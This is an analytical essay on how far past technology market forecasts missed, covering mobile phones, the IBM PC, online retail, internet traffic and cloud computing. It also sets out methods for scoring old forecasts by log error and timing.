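Nobody keeps a complete list of old forecasts, so any study of their errors relies on the ones that survive, and people tend to repeat the embarrassing ones. Information Age's *The Tech Sector Analysts* lists "dodgy" forecasts of online trade between businesses, including Gartner's $7.29 trillion by 2004, and compares them with US GDP of $10.1 trillion in 2001. The comparison is a little unfair, because figures for trade between businesses normally count the same dollar several times and GDP does not. Hartstein (2016), in *Prediction affliction*, recalls an analyst who expected virtual worlds such as Second Life to drive online investment. Lists of blunders leave out forecasts that were not blunders, such as IDC's $42 billion. Some famous forecasts may not be genuine. The origin of the best-known forecast about cellular phones, supposedly made for AT&T,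 is disputed.

Kelly complained that tables of forecasts and outcomes are rare, and he published one himself. Under the heading "Getting it wrong," he collected forecasts of mobile subscribers that had appeared in the trade press around 1991 and 1992, all of which were too low. The table is good evidence that forecasters could miss by a lot, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they did, because Kelly had no reason to include forecasts that turned out well.

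SandHill summarizes a review in which Bank of America Merrill Lynch also looked back at its own record. The bank said it had forecast in 2006 that the cloud market would reach $10.7 billion in four years, and that its estimates had grown 22-fold by 2013. This compares an old forecast with newer estimates of the addressable market, so it does not show how much customers spent.

Many of the original reports are hard to get. StorageNewsletter lists the 38-page report behind IDC's 2012 estimate at $4,500. Merrill Lynch forbade clients to pass on its research, according to the disclosures in Griffin and Tseng (2009), *Cloud Computing*. Outsiders usually see a press release or news story with the headline figure and little about what that figure includes.

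### Who pays for forecasts

Research firms have traditionally earned money from both the buyers and the sellers of technology, according to The Holmes Report's *Are Tech Analyst Firms Headed for Disruption?* Koch, in *Why corporations pay technology analysts $15 billion a year*, argues that many common practices look like conflicts of interest. Influencer Relations' *Warning* says that when readers get research free, either a vendor has paid for it or the research firm wants a wider audience. Banks have conflicts too. Merrill Lynch disclosed that it sought business from the companies it covered, and its 2009 cloud report promoted a list of twelve of them. Gartner says its research is free from outside influence and its analysts cannot invest in the companies they cover.

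Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, studied Gartner over several years, partly by watching its analysts and clients at work. An English council was choosing customer-management software and asked Gartner about a small vendor it liked. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the company and advised against it. The vendor replied that its product did not fit Gartner's categories. Another Gartner analyst then met the vendor and was impressed, but the council dropped it anyway. The way a research firm defines a market can therefore influence which companies get the sales that the firm later counts.

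Pollock and Williams also watched a Gartner analyst review old predictions in front of more than 200 people. In 1996 the analyst had predicted that distance learning would be mainstream on 80 percent of campuses by 2001. At the talk, about ten years after the prediction, few people in the audience thought this had happened yet. The analyst then asked how many campuses had courses taught partly online, which got a somewhat better response. The audience laughed along, and being wrong seems to have done the analyst little harm.

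None of this measures whether payment changes the numbers, and Pollock and Williams do not claim it does. IDC, which sells research to vendors, called its 2008 forecast conservative and admitted it had "traditionally underestimated growth" in online software. But the public record could be skewed even if every analyst were honest. Hartstein notes that vendors used to publish analysts' white papers that supported their sales pitch. If vendors mostly circulate the optimistic forecasts, those are the ones that reach the press and are easiest to find years later.

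### How to score an old forecast

Gartner's 2009 forecast that the cloud market would reach $150.1 billion in 2013 shows how to score a forecast fairly.

1. **Find the original.** Press reports change dates and drop definitions, and forecasters revise their numbers. Gartner (2010) forecast $148.8 billion for 2014, so within about a year it had pushed roughly the same market size back by a year. A score should say which version it is for.
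2. **Fix the boundary.** Gartner's forecast included advertising, which Pring expected to be 51 percent of the 2013 total.
3. **Fix the currency year.** Forecasters usually mean the dollars of the year they are forecasting. If Gartner had meant 2009 dollars, its forecast would be about $163 billion in 2013 dollars, because US consumer prices rose by about 9 percent in between.
4. **Name the outcome series.** It should use the same boundary as the forecast. In APMdigest's *Gartner Says Worldwide Public Cloud Services Market to Total $131 Billion*, Gartner still includes advertising, at 48 percent of the market in 2012. The $131 billion for 2013 is an estimate from before the year ended, so a later count on the same boundary would be better. Later counts can be misleading, though. Gartner (2017) put the 2017 market at about $260 billion, including $104.5 billion of advertising, and Gartner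 (2018) put the same year at $145.3 billion, apparently because it had stopped counting advertising.

On these terms the log error is ln(131/150.1) = −0.14, so the market was about 13 percent smaller than forecast. If advertising's share was still 48 percent in 2013, advertising accounted for about $14 billion of the $19 billion shortfall, and the rest of the market was only 7 percent below forecast. Comparing Gartner's original forecast with a count that leaves out advertising, about $68 billion, would give a log error of −0.79, and Gartner would seem to have overestimated the market by more than a factor of two.

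## Errors of size

Gartner's cloud forecast missed by about 13 percent. Forecasts of mobile phone use missed by far more, in one famous case by a factor of more than 100, and nearly all the ones people remember were too low. Much of the error came from the assumed maximum size of the market.

### How forecasters set a ceiling

A forecaster usually gets the ceiling from a multiplication:

ceiling = potential customers × share of them who would buy at the expected price

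AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system until 1984, used a trial in Chicago to estimate what share of people would subscribe to cellular phone service. According to Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, the trial opened in 1979 and served 2,000 real customers. AT&T wanted to learn how widely different kinds of business would adopt the service and how much the price mattered. The results gave the industry its standard estimate that 2 percent of the population would subscribe. The US had about 230 million people, so the ceiling was about 4.6 million subscribers.

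By late 1993 there were more than 13 million cellular subscribers, according to RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999). The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* (2000) puts the share of Americans with a mobile phone at more than 35 percent. The forecast ceiling of 2 percent therefore had a log error of at least ln(35/2) = 2.86, and the market was still growing.

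Early sales gave little warning that the standard ceiling was too low by a factor of 17. In 1986 the research firm Compucon surveyed 27 cellular systems and found 14 percent more subscribers after six months than originally forecast. In the cities ranked 11th to 20th by size, the number was 3 percent below forecast. Analysts raised their projections, and by about 1987 some expected at least 4 percent of the population to subscribe within five years, which was about right.

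The trial measured what people would buy in 1979, and the price was the first thing to change. In 1983 a handset cost $3,000 and service more than $100 a month, according to RCR Wireless' *25 Years* (2008). Around 1994, the marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia reported that the cheapest portable phones cost less than $100 and that operators gave many away to win subscribers. The Council of Economic Advisers found that the cost of a minute's call then fell by almost half between 1995 and 1999, while total calling time more than tripled.

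Cheaper phones brought in people the trial was not designed to measure. In 1988 businesses bought 71 percent of the cellular phones sold in the US, according to Sheth and Sisodia. By 1994 personal users made up 46.7 percent of customers and business users 45.6 percent. Kelly adds that some people bought a phone to feel safer and others used one to send data from a laptop.

Cellular service also spread to new countries. Sheth and Sisodia cite an estimate that countries launching it in 1984 had an average income of $14,500 a head, and that this figure would fall to $600 for those launching by 1998. Kelly found that people in Cambodia were already getting a mobile phone instead of a first fixed line.

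Counting existing customers would not have helped much either, because a shortage of radio channels had limited how many people could have the older car phones. In 1976 the Bell System had 545 mobile customers in New York City and 3,700 people on its waiting list.

The error was smaller for revenue than for subscriber numbers. US subscribers rose about 176-fold, from about 340,000 at the end of 1985 to more than 60 million in early 1999. Annual service revenue rose about 85-fold, from $354 million to nearly $30 billion, because the newer customers spent less. A forecast that was wrong about subscribers by a factor of ten might therefore have been wrong about revenue by a factor of only five.

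### The 900,000 forecast

The industry's best-known forecast was that the US would have 900,000 cellular users by 2000. The actual number was about 109 million, or 121 times as many, which is a log error of 4.80.

Accounts differ on who made the 900,000 forecast. Sheth and Sisodia credit Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and date the forecast to about ten years before they wrote. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* credits the consulting firm McKinsey, working for AT&T in 1980. The So What? newsletter's *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* also names McKinsey but says the 900,000 was for the whole world. In another version, Craig McCaw, who later built the largest US cellular operator, read the figure in an AT&T document in 1981 and took it as a reason to buy licenses.

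Most of these accounts could describe the same estimate, since a consultant's work would have ended up in AT&T's files. But the original does not seem to be public, so nobody can check who wrote it or which countries and customers it covered. The 900,000 figure is also hard to reconcile with the Chicago estimate, which implied a ceiling about five times as high. It may have counted only some kinds of user, or AT&T may have had several estimates and people remember the worst.

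The forecast probably did not drive AT&T out of mobile phones, although the story is usually told that way. Davis reports that AT&T told Congress in 1979 that it would build 35 systems covering 70 cities within five years, and that an AT&T subsidiary received the first commercial licenses after applications opened in June 1982. AT&T gave up the business only in 1984, when the government broke up the company and cellular service went to the regional telephone companies. RCR Wireless suggests that low expectations may have made this easier to accept. AT&T later paid around $12 billion for McCaw's company.

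AT&T was not unusual. In early 1984 Donald Porter, marketing director at the operator Telephone and Data Systems, predicted more than 2 million US subscribers by the end of the century. According to RCR Wireless, this seemed boastful at the time.

### Kelly's two rounds of forecasts

Kelly's collection of forecasts from 1991 and 1992, which he chose because they went wrong, covers Europe and the world.

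| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BIS Strategic Decisions | 1.9 million users of GSM, the digital standard, in Europe by 1995 | More than 7 million by mid-1995 |
| EMCI | 11.5 million cellular subscribers in Europe by 2000 | More than 19 million by mid-1995 |
| ETCO | 16 million, same market | Same |
| PA Consulting | 20 million, same market | Same |
| Motorola | 100 million worldwide by 2000 | More than 600 million |
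| Economic Services | Growth of 15 percent a year | 48.8 percent a year, 1991 to 1995 |

Europe passed two of the three forecasts for 2000 about five years early and by then had nearly passed the third. The 600 million figure comes from the Council of Economic Advisers, which in October 2000 expected more than 600 million subscribers by the end of the year. Because the figure is a minimum, every ratio calculated from it is also a minimum.

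Kelly also listed five forecasts for 2000 that had appeared in 1995, with the yearly growth that each implied. Those growth rates start from different subscriber totals. Motorola's implies 68 million subscribers in 1995 and Ericsson's implies 75 million, while Kelly put the total at just under 80 million. The table recalculates all the rates from 80 million.

| Forecaster | Forecast for 2000 (millions) | Growth as printed | Growth from 80 million | Actual ÷ forecast | Log error |
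|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola | 200 | 24.0% | 20.1% | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| MTA-EMCI | 246 | 28.3% | 25.2% | 2.4 | 0.89 |
| ITU | 260 | 29.5% | 26.6% | 2.3 | 0.84 |
| AT&T | 300 | 32.7% | 30.3% | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Ericsson | 350 | 36.1% | 34.3% | 1.7 | 0.54 |

All five forecasts were too low, including the one from Kelly's own organization. MTA-EMCI's forecast left out the newer digital networks that Americans called personal communications services (PCS). The actual figure includes them, so the comparison somewhat overstates the forecast's error.

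The errors are smaller than in the first round, partly because 2000 was closer. Motorola's forecasts allow a fair comparison because it is the only company with a worldwide forecast in both tables. Kelly's growth rate implies about 16 million subscribers in 1991, so Motorola's first forecast required growth of about 23 percent a year. Its second forecast was twice as high but required growth of about 20 percent a year. Actual growth averaged about 50 percent a year over both periods.

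The others were bolder, but all of them expected growth to slow sharply from the 48.8 percent of the previous four years. If they had simply extended the old rate, they would have written

80 × 1.488⁵ ≈ 584 million

which is close to what happened. Before calling them foolish, remember the makers of color televisions, who extrapolated in the same way and ended up with more than twice the capacity they needed. Another five years at 48.8 percent would have taken the world to about 4.3 billion subscribers, roughly two-thirds of everyone alive. Growth had to slow at some point, and in 1995 the data could not say when. It had in fact slowed once already and then picked up again in the early 1990s, which Kelly blamed for making two-year-old forecasts useless.

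The US record is more encouraging about learning. The table divides each log error by the horizon, the number of years between the forecast and its target date, because errors have more time to grow in longer forecasts.

| Forecast made | Forecast (millions) | Actual (millions) | Horizon (years) | Log error | Log error per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1980 | 0.9 by 2000 | 109 | 20 | 4.80 | 0.24 |
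| Early 1984 | 2 by 2000 | 109 | 17 | 4.00 | 0.24 |
| 1993 | 25 by 1997 | 55 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 1995 | 80 by 2000 | 109 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

RCR Wireless noted that in 1993 analysts joked about their old forecasts while issuing new ones that were just as far too low, as the table shows. Dataquest counted 32.1 million subscribers in 1995, so the 1993 forecast for 1997 was already out of date. The 1995 forecast, by EMCI, was for 80 million cellular and PCS users combined, according to RCR Wireless' *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts*. It was much more accurate, but it is only one forecast. EMCI also had an easier task than anyone forecasting the world market, because it did not need to guess which countries would adopt the technology next.

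### What counted as an IBM PC

IBM also planned for too few sales of its personal computer. *The IBM PC, Part 1* reports that the project team forecast sales of one million machines in three years. Corporate planners did not believe the forecast and cut the target to 200,000, which left IBM short of machines in late 1981. Sales matched the team's forecast, which was five times the planners' target.

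A more exact figure for IBM's plan, 241,683 machines in five years, also circulates. The size of the error depends on what counts as an IBM PC. IBM sold about 3.3 million of the original model before ending production in 1987, about 14 times the plan. Adding the XT, the AT, the PCjr and the rest of the line brings the total to about 7.4 million, or 31 times the plan. Including other companies' compatible machines, the total was about 60 million by the end of 1989.

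The last figure covers the whole market, so it cannot be used to score IBM's plan, which was only for IBM's own sales. IBM's planners underestimated the market by even more than IBM's own sales suggest, because other companies sold most of the machines.

### Ceilings from fitted curves

Forecasters who distrust judgment can fit a diffusion curve to actual sales and read off the ceiling. On a logistic curve, three counts taken at equal intervals are enough. Call them a, b and c. Then

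M = b × [b(a + c) − 2ac] ÷ (b² − ac)

where M is the ceiling. The important part is b² − ac. If growth is exactly steady, so that b/a equals c/b, this is zero and the curve has no ceiling. The estimate rests entirely on how much growth has slowed.

The Council of Economic Advisers' figures put US subscribers at 55.3 million in 1997, 69.2 million in 1998 and 86.0 million in 1999. Growth was 25.1 percent in the first year and 24.3 percent in the second, and the formula gives a ceiling of 561 million, about twice the population. Now suppose that the last count had been wrong by a million, which is a little over 1 percent:

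| 1999 count (millions) | Ceiling (millions) |
|---|---|
| 85 | 242 |
| 86 | 561 |
| 87 | None |

Real forecasters use more than three counts, which helps, but many different ceilings still fit early data almost equally well. A small error in the counts or a temporary slowdown can therefore determine which ceiling they forecast.

Perfect counts would not solve this if the market has more than one group of buyers. Take an invented market in which 10 million business users adopt first and 90 million consumers follow:

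business users = 10 / (1 + e^(−0.8(t − 6)))

consumers = 90 / (1 + e^(−0.6(t − 14)))

A single logistic curve through the totals for years 6, 7 and 8 (5.7, 8.2 and 10.7 million) has a ceiling of about 16 million, while the true ceiling is 100 million. The estimate is too low because growth slows as the business users run out, well before the whole market is full. Forecasters could easily have made a similar error with US cellular phones. Growth dropped to 32 percent in 1992 and rebounded to 46 percent in 1993, according to Sheth and Sisodia, while the customers were changing from businesses to families.

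The estimated ceiling can also be too high. Gartner's smartphone counts for 2012 to 2014 give a ceiling of 1.79 billion phones a year. The counts for 2013 to 2015 give 1.61 billion, and those for 2014 to 2016 give 1.53 billion, close to the nearly 1.5 billion phones people bought in 2016. The estimate improved as the slowdown became visible, but by then most of the growth was over and a forecast was much less useful.

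### Markets that forecasters overestimated

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, telecom companies believed that traffic was growing by 800 percent a year. Executives, officials and the press all accepted the number, according to SAS's *How important is accurate telecom forecasting?* (2011). Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research labs, studied the actual traffic and concluded that it was at best doubling every year. At 800 percent growth, traffic would multiply by nine each year and reach 729 times its starting level after three years. Doubling would bring it to 8 times, so the forecast would be about 91 times too high. Odlyzko published his findings, but few people took notice. Telecom firms and their suppliers later lost more than a trillion dollars in market value.

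The internet shows that even a hugely successful market can fall far short of expectations. Other products came nowhere near their forecasts. In 2002 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, predicted that the tablet PC would be the most popular form of PC sold in America within five years, according to Scientific American. In 2007 Americans were still buying ordinary desktops and laptops. Tablets sold in large numbers after Apple launched the iPad in 2010, so part of this error was in the date.

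In 1996 Kelly listed Iridium, a satellite network that would connect calls from almost anywhere, among the services coming soon, but called demand for satellite service a big unknown. Iridium opened in November 1998 and went bankrupt the following August. Its main backer, Motorola, had twice forecast far too few cellular subscribers. Those low forecasts may be connected to its backing of Iridium, since anyone who expected ordinary cellular service to reach few people and places would naturally see plenty of room for a satellite phone.

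Forecasters also suffer less when their forecasts are too low than when they are too high. Kelly says that mobile operators ran short of handsets and network capacity, but demand was so strong that they easily met the targets in their business plans. An operator in that position has little reason to replace its forecaster, and Kelly considers it understandable to err towards caution.

### Is underestimation the rule?

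Nearly all the low forecasts above concern mobile phones and PCs, and people look up old forecasts of those products because they became enormous. This alone would make forecasters look timid. Suppose that forecasters cannot tell 100 new products apart, and predict that each will sell 10 million units. Ten of them sell 91 million each and the other ninety sell 1 million. Average sales are

(10 × 91 + 90 × 1) ÷ 100 = 10 million

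so the forecasts were right on average. But every hit sold nine times its forecast, and every flop sold a tenth. A historian who studies only the hits will conclude that forecasters always aim too low. The typical forecast in this example was ten times too high.

Real forecasters can tell products apart to some extent, so the effect is weaker than this, but it is still strong enough that the mobile record cannot establish a general rule. Even among successful products, forecasts have erred in both directions. The 2011 smartphone forecasts were too low, Gartner's 2009 cloud forecast was slightly too high, and the satellite television forecast was nearly right.

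In these cases, estimates of maximum market size were much too low when forecasters counted a product's early buyers at its early price and the price then collapsed, as with mobile phones. They were too high when forecasters assumed a mass market before the product had attracted one, as with satellite phones and early tablets. To learn which error is more common, someone would have to collect forecasts for every new product of a period, including forgotten ones, before looking at how any of them turned out.

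## Errors of timing

Analysts who predicted in the late 1990s that online shopping would become common were right, but they misjudged when it would happen. US government counts show how many years off they were.

### Online trade

Forrester's 1999 press release *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* forecast that Americans would spend $20.2 billion online that year and more than $184 billion in 2004. The Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004* puts online retail sales for 2004 at $71 billion.

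Forrester became more optimistic just as online retailers started going out of business. In 1998 it expected sales of $108 billion in 2003, including travel, according to InternetNews' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003*. In 2000 it forecast $154 billion for 2003 and $269 billion for 2005. One of its analysts admits in Forrester's *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales* that internet retailers had been "dropping like flies all year." The new 2003 forecast was further from actual sales of $57 billion, although forecasts normally improve as the date approaches.

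Forecasts of online trade between businesses were more than ten times larger. Forrester forecast $2.7 trillion for the US in 2004 in *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004*. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, expected $2.8 trillion in 2003, according to InternetNews' *Higher Growth Rates Predicted for B2B E-Commerce*.

The table compares these forecasts with government counts. The later counts come from the Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2006* and *2011 E-Stats*, and from MarTech's *U.S. Ecommerce Retail Sales Hit $261B In 2013, Annual Census Data Shows*. Where the market reached a level between two counts, the date is a linear interpolation.

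| Forecast | Level | Forecast date | Census count for that date | Level reached | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, retail | $154 billion | 2003 | $57 billion | About 2009 | 6 |
| Forrester, retail | $184 billion | 2004 | $71 billion | Between 2010 and 2011 | 6.6 |
| Forrester, retail | $269 billion | 2005 | $87 billion | After 2013 | More than 8 |
| BCG, business trade | $2.8 trillion | 2003 | $1.6 trillion | Soon after 2006 | 3.3 |
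| Forrester, business trade | $2.7 trillion | 2004 | $1.8 trillion | 2006 at the earliest | At least 2 |

Online retail had already taken off by 1999, but Forrester overestimated how fast it would grow. Its forecast of $184 billion for 2004 required growth of about 56 percent a year, but the Census Bureau measured 26 percent a year between 2000 and 2004. The g × d rule gives a delay of 2.2 years, assuming that sales followed Forrester's path with a constant delay. The market would then have reached $184 billion in early 2006, but it took more than four years longer because it kept growing more slowly than Forrester's path.

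The size of the delay also depends on whose sales figures are used. RetailWire's *Online Retailing* gives Forrester's own figure for 2004 as $145 billion, which is twice the Census figure. Travel probably explains much of the gap, because Forrester had included it in 1998 and the Census Bureau classes it as a service. On Forrester's count, sales were only 21 percent below the forecast of $184 billion. At the 14 percent annual growth that Forrester then expected, they would have reached that level 1.8 years late.

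Forrester's count can also be split into households and spending. It had expected 49 million households to spend about $3,750 each. RetailWire gives 37 million households, which works out at about $3,900 each:

ln(37/49) + ln(3,919/3,755) = ln(145/184)

−0.28 + 0.04 = −0.24

Online shoppers spent slightly more than Forrester expected, but there were a quarter fewer of them. A few years later, Forrester expected growth in new shoppers to pick up again between 2007 and 2009, when half of American homes would have broadband.

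Among the forecasts of trade between businesses, BCG's is the easiest to check because both BCG and the Census Bureau count electronic data interchange (EDI), the private computer links that companies already used to exchange orders. EDI made up $579 billion of BCG's $671 billion total for 1998. Forrester counted only orders placed over the internet, so the two-year delay in the table greatly understates its error. In 2004 EDI accounted for 85 percent of merchant wholesalers' online sales. If the share was similar for manufacturers, internet orders came to about $270 billion, a tenth of Forrester's forecast. The true figure may be higher, since some EDI orders traveled over the internet.

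Comparing a forecast with a total that covers a different market can even make an overestimate look like an underestimate. Forrester forecast $1.3 trillion of internet trade between US businesses for 2003, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Forrester* (1998). That is too low compared with the Census total of $1.6 trillion, which includes EDI, but too high compared with the total without EDI, which was probably nearer $240 billion.

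More than 90 percent of the firms in Forrester's research planned to buy and sell on the internet. Those plans may well have been sincere, but many large companies already had a working system, electronic data interchange (EDI), and no urgent reason to replace it. EDI still carried 75.5 percent of merchant wholesalers' online sales in 2006.

Gartner forecast that worldwide B2B e-commerce would grow from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004, more than doubling every year, according to Datamation's *Worldwide B2B E-Commerce Market to Soar to $7 Trillion*. When the economy turned down, Gartner cut the 2004 figure to $6.0 trillion and forecast $8.5 trillion for 2005, as Multichannel Merchant's *B-to-B E-Commerce Projections Lowered* reports. The revision delayed the point at which trade would reach $7.29 trillion by only about half a year.

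### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published a report stating that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The figure came from UUNET, a large network operator, according to *Growth in the "New Economy"*. Doubling every 100 days means that traffic multiplies by

2^(365/100) ≈ 12.6

each year. Other people said three months, which gives a factor of 16.

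Odlyzko explains in *Internet growth* that the claim was roughly true for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Traffic had doubled each year in the early 1990s, and it went back to doubling each year from early 1997, but people kept quoting the rate from 1995 and 1996.

Odlyzko also shows that anyone could have checked the claim with simple arithmetic. At the end of 1994 the main US network carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months for six years would have multiplied this by almost 17 million. With 500 million users, each would have had to average about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

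Few outsiders had better data. Carriers treated their traffic figures as trade secrets, so analysts had to build an overall picture from what carriers and equipment makers told them, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. Some of those who repeated the claim that traffic was doubling rapidly stood to gain from it. In 2000 James Crowe, head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that the rapid doubling proved fiber supply could not meet demand.

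Gerald Faulhaber, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Knowledge at Wharton that carriers laid fiber because they believed traffic was doubling every three months, and that they put it where it was cheap to lay. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) quotes *The Economist*'s estimate that transmission capacity grew 500-fold while demand quadrupled. If capacity and demand matched at the start, capacity ended up at 125 times demand. Even if demand had then doubled every year, it would have taken about seven years to catch up.

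The traffic claim does not fully explain the glut. The capacity of each strand of fiber grew 100-fold, while the amount of fiber grew only about fivefold. If carriers had installed the better equipment, there would have been a glut even without new cable. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, attribute the boom to changes in technology and regulation, although they also describe market forecasts as highly inaccurate. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, put more weight on beliefs about traffic. They argue that high growth, and the popular impression of even higher growth, drove investment until investors noticed how far capacity exceeded demand.

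Odlyzko partially tests whether more bandwidth would have made traffic grow faster, using the link between SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, and the United States. Traffic from the US grew by 88 percent a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while the link's capacity grew by 165 percent a year. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of a badly congested link in December 1998, traffic growth sped up only briefly. This suggests that people need time to find uses for a faster network, though it is weak evidence about homes with slow modems because SWITCH's users were at universities.

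### What a market has to wait for

Mobile phones took off sooner because prices fell. Other markets also had to wait for complements, the products and services that make a new product useful. Mobile internet, for example, needed faster networks, suitable handsets and services that people would pay for.

European telecom companies spent $105 billion on licenses for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, according to *Rational Exuberance* in strategy+business. They expected people to use the mobile internet for shopping and entertainment. Growth projections for this market varied by as much as 100 percent across ten studies published between 1999 and 2002, and the market fell well short of most expectations.

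When the article appeared, a two-megabyte file took more than three hours to download to a phone, compared with about five seconds on a full 3G network. The European 3G networks were about 18 months from completion. The article estimated that customers would not have the bandwidth they needed for at least four years. Phones also had tiny screens, and American customers already had computers at home and at work that did the same things better.

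Delay was expensive because the operators paid for the licenses before they had any 3G customers. If they had borrowed the whole $105 billion at 6 percent, each year of waiting would have cost them $6.3 billion in interest.

A product that depends on several complements is likely to be late even if each forecast is reasonable. Suppose a service needs four complements and each has an 80 percent chance of being ready on time. If the delays are independent, the chance that all four are ready is

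0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

The service cannot start until the last complement arrives. Delays are often related, because a recession can slow every complement at once, and the chance that all of them arrive on time is then higher than if the delays were independent. In either case, a forecaster should base the start date on the slowest complement and ignore the average.

Sometimes the missing complement is a way of getting the product into homes. According to MediaPost's *Future Schlock*, Forrester predicted in 2000 that 53 million American homes would have a digital video recorder by 2005. In March 2007 Forrester counted 13 million and forecast 65 million by 2011, mainly because cable and satellite companies were building recorders into the boxes they supplied to customers.

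Regulation can also change when a market takes off. Kelly credits the growth of mobile phones in Japan partly to the government, which deregulated handset sales in April 1994, and partly to new operators. Japanese subscribers rose from 4.3 million to 8.05 million in 1995. In Italy and Germany, the market took off only after operators replaced national technical standards with international ones. Anyone forecasting each country's market would have had to predict what officials and standards bodies would do. Kelly also expected digital networks to take off slowly in countries where many people already had good analog phones, which resembles what happened with EDI.

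Changes inside customer firms are the hardest of these causes to see from outside. Forrester scored its ten predictions about cloud computing for 2011, marking four correct, one wrong and five "incomplete," and concluded that markets "move much slower than any of us would like." "Incomplete" is a generous grade for predictions that had not come true by the end of the year they were made for. One of the four correct predictions was that cloud standards would still not have arrived.

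Most of the reasons Forrester gave concern people and procedures. Forrester had expected outside specialists to run three times as many private clouds as companies ran themselves, but IT departments wanted to try building their own first, partly because outsourcing an important innovation felt like failure. Companies in the same industry were slow to share a cloud because one of them had to run it and pay for it. Developers did not wait for the IT department, and the share of them using cloud services doubled in a year. IDC's forecast of total cloud spending over the same period was about right, so a market can grow on schedule while its customers reorganize more slowly than expected.

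### Growth that peaks twice

Growth in mobile phones slowed in the early 1990s and then sped up again. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve during the slowdown would have wrongly concluded that the market was nearing its ceiling. Kelly found the same slowdown and recovery in virtually every country, though at different times.

The invented market from the previous section, with 10 million business users and 90 million consumers who come later, follows the same pattern. Growth falls from 44 percent in year 7 to 25 percent in year 9, then climbs back to 36 percent in year 12. The single curve fitted to years 6, 7 and 8 is wrong about the timing as well as the ceiling. It reaches its midpoint in year 7, but the market reaches half its ceiling between years 13 and 14. A phone company relying on the curve would think its fastest growth was over just as the larger group of customers was about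 to arrive.

In Hong Kong, growth had slowed because operators had run out of radio capacity, and it picked up when those limits eased. A forecaster could have learned from the countries where the second peak came earliest, but only by asking why growth had slowed, because a subscriber count doesn't show whether operators were short of radio channels or customers.

### Studies that score dates

Most studies that score forecast dates cover technologies rather than markets. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarizes several such studies. In a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, compared with 14 percent of those 11 or more years ahead.

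Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast horizon, before or after the predicted year. A forecast made 10 years ahead could therefore miss by three years and still count, and one made 20 years ahead could miss by six. Long-range forecasts did much worse than short-range ones despite the wider margin.

The same rule can apply to market forecasts. Forrester's 1999 retail forecast had a five-year horizon, so the rule allowed it to be up to 1.5 years late. It was 6.6 years late by the Census count and 1.8 years late by Forrester's own, so it fails either way. Gartner's 2011 smartphone forecast was allowed an error of about 1.4 years and was 1.5 years early, so it narrowly fails. IDC's 2008 cloud forecast passes.

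Other studies report much better results. Albright (2002) reviewed technology forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 and found that about 80 percent of those for computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half of those in other fields. Halal (2013) reports that forecasts of when a technology would reach 30 percent adoption in industrialized countries had average errors of +3 and −1 years at a ten-year horizon. Errors of that size would pass the test that Fye and colleagues used.

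The scoring rules explain at least some of the disagreement. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 is right whether the thing appears in 1975 or 1999. Kott and Perconti used a similar rule to score 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and found that overall accuracy was quite high. They counted a technology as available if it was on sale, was in experimental use or had passed its final tests. They deliberately did not require wide adoption by armies, because adoption depends on politics and war. Halal's rule requires 30 percent adoption, but experts apparently judged whether a technology had reached that level, and a generous judgment can hide a delay of several years.

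So the high scores mostly reflect people's ability to predict what will be possible. Someone in 1999 could have correctly predicted that Americans would be able to buy almost anything online by 2004, but a forecast of how much they would buy was wrong by a factor of more than two.

### Too much in the short run, too little in the long run?

Amara's law, named after the American futurist Roy Amara, is the popular saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. A proper test requires predictions for two dates, made at the same time by the same forecaster. If the law holds, the log error should be negative at the earlier date and positive at the later one.

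| Forecast | Earlier date | Log error | Later date | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester (2000), US online retail | 2003 | −0.99 | 2005 | −1.13 |
| Gartner (2011), smartphones | 2012 | +0.08 | 2015 | +0.25 |
| Internet traffic doubling every 100 days | After 1 year | −1.84 | After 3 years | −5.51 |

In the last row, the actual figure is Odlyzko's estimate that traffic doubled each year. None of the errors changes sign, and in every row the error grows. This is what you would expect when a forecaster gets a growth rate wrong. If the market's log growth rate is g and the forecaster expects f, the log error after h years is

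(g − f) × h

which keeps the same sign however long you wait. Amara's law would hold if forecasters drew straight lines through markets that grow exponentially. Take a market that starts at 1 and doubles every year, and a forecaster who expects it to gain 50 a year. After three years the forecast is about 150 and the market is 8. After ten years the forecast is about 500 and the market is 1,024. But the forecasters in the table expected rapid percentage growth from the start.

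Five years may be too short to test the law's claim that long-run forecasts are too low. Mobile phones fit that claim, since the forecast of 900,000 for 2000 was far too low. But they contradict the claim that short-run forecasts are too high, because forecasts made only four or five years ahead were also too low. For online retail, the evidence for a long-run underestimate is thin. In about 2005, Forrester expected sales to multiply by 2.18 between 2004 and 2010. By the Census count they multiplied by 2.35, so the forecast was slightly too low.

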